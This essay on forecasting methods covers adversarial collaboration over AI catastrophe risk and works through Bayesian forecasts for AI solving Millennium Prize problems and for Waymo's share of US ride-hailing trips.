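Sometimes one side doesn't trust the people whose opinions would settle the question. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley would lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15% if they did, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought a "yes" was unlikely, so the answer would probably widen the gap between them. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said it wouldn't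 change their forecast. The sceptics' own best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

The two sides also had different ideas of how a catastrophe would happen. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, so progress in lethal technology mattered to their forecasts, but it made no difference to the median concerned participant's. An accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem (getting AI to act as people intend) would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

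Someone with a very low forecast must also think a large proportional increase in it is unlikely. If they give catastrophe a 0.1% chance, they can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 1%.

Other popular subjects of debate were poor cruxes for both groups. The median person in either group wouldn't change their forecast of the risk if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would be more worried, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their forecast. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of danger.

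The rankings are fragile, because each group had only 11 people and there is little evidence that anyone is good at this kind of conditional forecast. After ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said two worsening AI disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the same group's answer was 17%, below their starting point. They had also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, but shortly afterward policy news led three of them to lower theirs.

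### A crux that seems to have resolved

One of the ten-minute questions asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on proof-checking software, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Under the project's rules, a panel of the funder's researchers decides whether the AI supplied the key pieces, but it is hard to see how the panel could say no.

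The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the group less worried about AI thought it more likely. But the answer should hardly affect their dispute. The concerned group's median chance of catastrophe was 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", while the sceptics' was 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". Participants had therefore indicated three years earlier that this striking event in the history of AI would be a weak crux. The METR question may not resolve until the end of 2030.

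### The joint essay of 2025

*AI 2027* appeared in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay from conversations with both teams, who rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

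The teams agreed that AI would remain a "normal technology" until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do almost everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. They gave dates for several of their shared expectations.

| Shared expectation | What they still disputed | Evidence from 2026 |
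|---|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores say about real work | Naam found that AI reliably completes much shorter tasks in companies' own use than on METR's tests |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether a fix takes five to ten years or much longer | Too early to tell |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | *AI 2027* authors' medians ran from 2030 to 2035, while the others didn't expect it any time soon | *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 |
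| AI won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029 | What limits AI research once AI does most of it | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics |

The last expectation looks the shakiest. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies seeing, so it is still debatable whether the AI agents solved the problem independently. The result is also in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Still, both teams seem to have expected too little of AI. When opponents agree, a forecaster can rule out some kinds of bias, but both sides may still be wrong in the same direction.

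The two teams disagreed most about what holds AI back. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and the need for real-world data to limit progress, and they think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The teams agreed more easily on policy. Both want independent audits, oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and think that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

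The essay has the coordinator and joint authorship that the 2001 protocol calls for, but not the tests. Many of its forecasts will be hard to score because its authors used words such as "possible" or wrote that nobody would be "that surprised". One reader asked in the comments which evidence over the next two or three years would change each side's mind most. The essay doesn't answer this question, although its authors were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures.

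### Whether the lack of agreement is a failure

The 2023 participants worked for two months and ended with about the same views they had started with. The obvious explanations are that the method failed or that one side's arguments weren't good enough. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project favors the second, saying that if a long argument can't persuade smart people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it is a poor argument.

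The sceptics' record doesn't settle the matter, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and were only as accurate as the experts across the tournament's near-term questions. The groups may also have understood each other less well than it seemed. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each side could summarize the other's arguments, but another commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

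It may also be wrong to expect agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants in the 2023 project had less reason to change their minds, because they mostly exchanged arguments they could have read elsewhere and the decisive evidence won't arrive until 2030. Both sides recorded what would change their minds, which is part of Kahneman's procedure, but the test is still running.

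So far, the project has mapped the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) claims to do much of the same with far less effort, by analysing what prominent people said about AI on a podcast. That is a fair challenge, although the claim promotes the study's own method. Unlike the podcast arguments, the 2023 project includes participants' probabilities and their commitments about changing their minds in 2030, so people will be able to check whether they keep those commitments.

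In my-number terms, the map can't replace agreement for someone who needs a single forecast.

The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. When the two sides are this far apart, the choice of averaging method matters more than anything they learned from each other, so it is more honest to report both forecasts.

### A procedure for a small team

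The forecaster and the critic of the coding assistant can do all this in a few weeks. They first agree on the exact question and choose an arbiter, such as an engineer whose team won't get the tool. Each sends the arbiter a probability and the reasons for it before seeing the other's. They then swap their three best sources, and each summarizes the other's case, revising the summary until the other accepts it.

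They then list cruxes, which are events that will resolve soon and could change their minds. An AI model can suggest cruxes, but its suggestions need checking. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose cruxes for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far prices moved when each crux resolved. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments.

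Suppose they settle on a four-week trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without the assistant. The table gives their hypothetical forecasts.

| | Forecaster | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial shows a gain of at least 10% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Chance that the assistant succeeds over the year, now | 58% | 30% | 28 points |
| The same, if the trial shows the gain | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
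| The same, if it doesn't | 25% | 15% | 10 points |

This is a much better crux than the METR question was for Blake and Yael, because either outcome would shrink the gap by about half or more. The arbiter checks that each person's numbers are consistent. For the forecaster, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58%, which matches their overall forecast.

They can also bet on the trial. If the critic charges the forecaster $45 for a promise to pay $100 after a gain of at least 10%, each expects to make $15. Betting discourages exaggeration and leaves a record of who was right. The stakes should be small, and nobody who runs the trial or reports its results should take part. People who don't want to gamble can compare Brier scores instead.

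People can also bet on short-term cruxes when nobody could collect on a bet about the main question, such as human extinction. On the METR question, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave 1%. If the concerned participant paid the sceptic $13 for a bet that returns $100 if the answer is yes, each would expect to gain $12.

When the trial ends, the arbiter releases the data to both people at once, and each gives a new probability before they discuss it. If the forecaster had promised to drop to 25% after a poor result but now says 50%, the forecaster has to explain why in writing. The two then write a joint note giving both probabilities, the trial result and any remaining disagreements. If they end at 80% and 65%, they probably agree closely enough for the firm to make its decision.

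## Two forecasts worked from start to finish

If the forecaster and the critic finish at 80% and 65%, the firm still needs one number. They can get it by averaging their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 1.39 for 80% and 0.62 for 65%. The average is 1.00, which converts back to 73%.

The forecaster starts with a base rate or a trend, written as odds, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each report, adjusted for how the source chose what to report. The forecaster then corrects the result using the record of past forecasts on that kind of question and pools it with other people's forecasts. Finally, the forecaster repeats the whole calculation with different assumptions about the sources' bias and reports the range.

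The steps before pooling are all multiplication, so their order doesn't matter. Pooling adds a new risk of double counting, because the other forecasters may have relied on the same reports or already corrected for the same record.

Both examples below are LEAP questions that the superforecaster Dan Mayland discusses in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland is a co-author of LEAP, and the institute picked him for the interview, so his forecasts are not a random sample of the panel's.

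### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2030

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By September 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That summer LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve one, by the end of 2030. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, while Mayland said 40%. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more.

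This forecast uses only what people knew in September 2025. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a related question on Metaculus, but the 38% it showed in November 2025 comes too late to use. The likelihood ratios are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

Six problems had each gone unsolved for about 25 years since 2000, and the Poincaré conjecture for about two and a half. That makes one solution in 153 problem-years. Six problems over the 5.3 years to the end of 2030 add up to 32 problem-years, so the expected number of solutions is 32/153, or 0.21, and the chance of at least one is:

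1 − e^(−0.21) = 19%

Mayland objects that the problems are about 100 years old on average, much older than the prize. Counting 700 problem-years instead of 153 would cut the chance from 19% to about 4%. But the institute chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not contain any solutions, and including them makes the base rate too low. The 19% is still uncertain because it rests on a single solution, and the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 69%. If AI would play a substantial part in four out of five solutions, which is a guess, the starting forecast is 15%.

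The most important report was Demis Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Press coverage later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis benefits if people believe in DeepMind's AI, but his claim had a deadline, and people would notice if it failed. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited it as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast.

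Suppose Hassabis would have said this 40% of the time if AI was going to succeed by 2030 and 20% if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. The president knows the problems well but presumably hadn't seen DeepMind's unpublished work, so this statement gets a ratio of 0.75. Together, the two statements raise the odds from 15:85 to 22.5:85, a probability of 21%.

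The forecaster next adjusts for the track record. The tournament results, published in September 2025 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, supported tripling generalists' odds on tests that a program can mark. An open research problem is very different from such a test, so this forecast only doubles the odds, to 45:85, or 35%. Having made that correction here, the forecaster does not adjust anyone else's numbers.

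Pooling the experts' 20.4% with Mayland's 40% gives 29%:

(−1.36 − 0.41) / 2 = −0.88, which converts back to 29%

Adding the worked forecast of 35% as a third opinion gives 31%. Equal weights are generous to Mayland, because his forecast is one person's and the experts' figure is the median of 277. If the experts' median counted three times as much as his forecast, pooling those two forecasts alone would give 25%.

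Two outside forecasts from that summer were close to these numbers. The Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave 26.8% for the same period, even though it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Only 18 people had forecast on the Metaculus question.

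The last step is to vary the weight on Hassabis's statement.

| Treatment of Hassabis's statement | Likelihood ratio | Worked forecast | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of hype | 0.5 | 12% | 22% |
| Ignored | 1 | 21% | 26% |
| Moderate weight | 2 | 35% | 31% |
| Heavy weight | 4 | 51% | 36% |

The forecaster would report 31%, with a range from 22% to 36%. The worked forecast alone ranges from 12% to 51%, so this one source matters more than the pooled range suggests. The statement also enters the pool twice, because Mayland relied on it too. Leaving Mayland out lowers the estimate from 31% to 27%.

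### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis spoke. The agents ran on a model that the public couldn't use, and a computer checked the proof in the language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed on 20 November.

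AI had therefore done what LEAP asked about four years before the deadline. The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes makes little difference here, because LEAP's question counts substantial help from AI as well as a solution by AI alone. OpenAI's own paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). That shared credit would be a problem for the stricter Metaculus question.

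LEAP has not yet scored the forecasts, so the table gives both possible results.

| Forecast for 2030 | Probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the lower quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median expert | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Median expert pooled with Mayland | 29% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Worked forecast after pooling | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
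| Expert at the upper quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A "no" is still possible because LEAP relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute to say that someone has found a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee to examine it. A prize by the end of 2030 therefore requires publication by the end of 2028, and preferably well before. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge posted his proof as code on his own website, not as a research paper. The two years have therefore probably not started. The award for the Poincaré conjecture came about seven years after publication, and the same wait would push either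 of the new proofs past the deadline.

The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that it is probably correct, but its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the process as "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute welcomes the formally verified Riemann proof but expects an arduous struggle before people understand it. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, but that shouldn't matter because the institute doesn't accept submissions.

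Mayland used the two-year rule to put the chance of a "yes" by the end of 2027 at 2%, because a prize by then would have needed a publication in 2025. That may have been a little too confident. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a resolution rule that requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, and doesn't mention a prize. If the institute endorses one of the proofs next year without awarding anything, LEAP could count that as a "yes", and Mayland's 2% would score 0.96. For 2030, with two computer-checked proofs and four years left, the chance of a formal "yes" is now perhaps 80%.

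The rule also makes the experts' 20.4% forecast look more reasonable than its score suggests. A panelist who saw a 40% chance that AI would succeed, and a 50% chance that the institute would confirm a success in time, should have answered 20%. Many panelists with low forecasts cited the rule. Others wrongly doubted that current AI could do this kind of mathematics at all.

### What Hassabis's near miss is worth

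Suppose a reliable company leader's dated predictions come true 60% of the time and an unreliable one's 20% of the time. One successful prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the leader is reliable from 50% to 75%. This update is useful, but it applies only to that leader and assumes the prediction succeeded.

Hassabis was talking about DeepMind, but OpenAI got there first, about two months after his outer limit of July 2026. In July 2025 a tiny Manifold market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, gave DeepMind's own team a 22% chance. His statement was wrong about DeepMind's schedule, but it was still excellent evidence that people working with AI were close to solving the problem, which made it useful for LEAP's question about AI in general.

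People also remember the statement because it nearly came true, so it isn't a fair sample of company leaders' predictions. The case still supports giving more weight than usual to an insider who names a specific result and a date, when outsiders will be able to check the result. It gives much less reason to trust an executive who says that AI will transform medicine, or who announces how many customers a service will have.

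### Driverless ride-hailing in 2027

LEAP also asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in driverless cars in 2027. It gave panelists a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland expected the share to double every year:

0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%

The experts' median of 7.3% implies the share would triple every year. Mayland suspected the experts assumed that fast progress in AI would carry over to cars on the road, even though each new city brings more regulation and someone has to build the vehicles.

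The baseline is dated too early. Murphy and colleagues divided 36,000 driverless trips a day by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, but the 36,000 is Waymo's figure for April 2025, not late 2024. Starting the doubling in April 2025 gives about 1.2% by mid-2027, so the wrong date accounts for nearly half of Mayland's 2.2%.

Newer data mostly come from Waymo, the dominant company. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* covers Waymo's announcement of 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026. FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure* collects the later figures.

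| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source of the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides a week | 250,000 (April 2025), 500,000 (March 2026) | "Over half a million" (17 November 2026) | Waymo's spokesperson |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (second quarter of 2026) | 6 million (24 November 2026) | Probably Waymo |
| Vehicles | 3,871 (June 2026) | 4,488 (November 2026) | Safety recall filings |

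The recall filings are the best check on the company's claims, because the company is accountable to a regulator for them. They count cars, though, so the forecaster must convert cars to rides. If Waymo provided 500,000 rides a week with 3,871 cars in June, each car provided about 129 a week, and at that rate 4,488 cars would now provide about 580,000. Scaling by miles instead gives 770,000, but total miles include empty driving and testing, and rise with longer freeway trips.

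Waymo's silence points to the lower figure. Its parent company, Alphabet, gave no weekly total on its July and October earnings calls, although Waymo had announced each earlier milestone promptly. Alphabet would probably have mentioned a total of 750,000 rides a week. FutureSearch puts the true number between 550,000 and 700,000, and expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 early next year. For quantities, averaging the logarithms is the equivalent of averaging log-odds. Pooling 580,000 and 650,000 this way gives 614,000. The pool excludes LEAP's 7.3% because the experts gave it before any of these data existed.

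Growth in 2027 is harder to guess. Rides doubled in the 11 months to March 2026, but regulators have since intervened. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's use of freeways on 11 November after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and called its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, though Potter counts 15 areas. The five include the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Mayland had already named an accident followed by a regulatory backlash as a way his forecast might turn out too high, and said that one flat year would make a big difference.

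The next table gives Waymo's average share over 2027 for different starting points and growth rates, assuming the whole ride-hailing market grows by 5% a year.

| Weekly rides now | Up 30% during 2027 | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, Waymo's stated minimum | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 580,000, from the number of cars | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 770,000, from miles | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

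Applying another doubling to the pooled starting point gives 0.8%. Adding 0.1 percentage points for Tesla and other rivals makes the forecast 0.9%, with an 80% range from 0.6% to 1.8%. The range extends further above the forecast than below it because a rival could turn many existing cars into driverless taxis at once, which was Mayland's other worry. There is perhaps a 5% chance of reaching his 2.2%, which would take an average of about 2.4 million driverless rides a week through 2027, roughly four times today's number. Reaching the experts' 7.3% would take 8 million rides a week.

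The 0.9% already reflects the fact that companies launching robotaxis have usually been late. Waymo had aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and on these numbers it will get there around September 2027. Cutting the 0.9% further for lateness would count the same record twice. The forecast should rise if Waymo regains the freeways early in the year, or if the new Hyundai cars that it expects to add from December arrive in large numbers.

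### Where the discount helped

Mayland was well above the experts on the mathematics question and well below them on driverless cars. He doesn't seem to have discounted enthusiasm by a fixed amount, and doing so would have worked badly. Suppose a forecaster halves the odds of every optimistic forecast about AI. Mayland's 40% on the Millennium problems becomes 25%, and if the answer is "yes", its Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.56. The experts' 7.3% for driverless rides becomes just under 4%, which is better but still about four times the current estimate.

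The panelists who dismissed Hassabis were right that executives exaggerate, but they gave too little thought to the kind of claim he was making. A proof has to succeed only once, while Waymo has to succeed hundreds of thousands of times a week. The prize committee is now the main source of delay in the mathematics forecast. The ride-hailing forecast won't be scored until 2028, so the case for discounting executives' claims there is still provisional.
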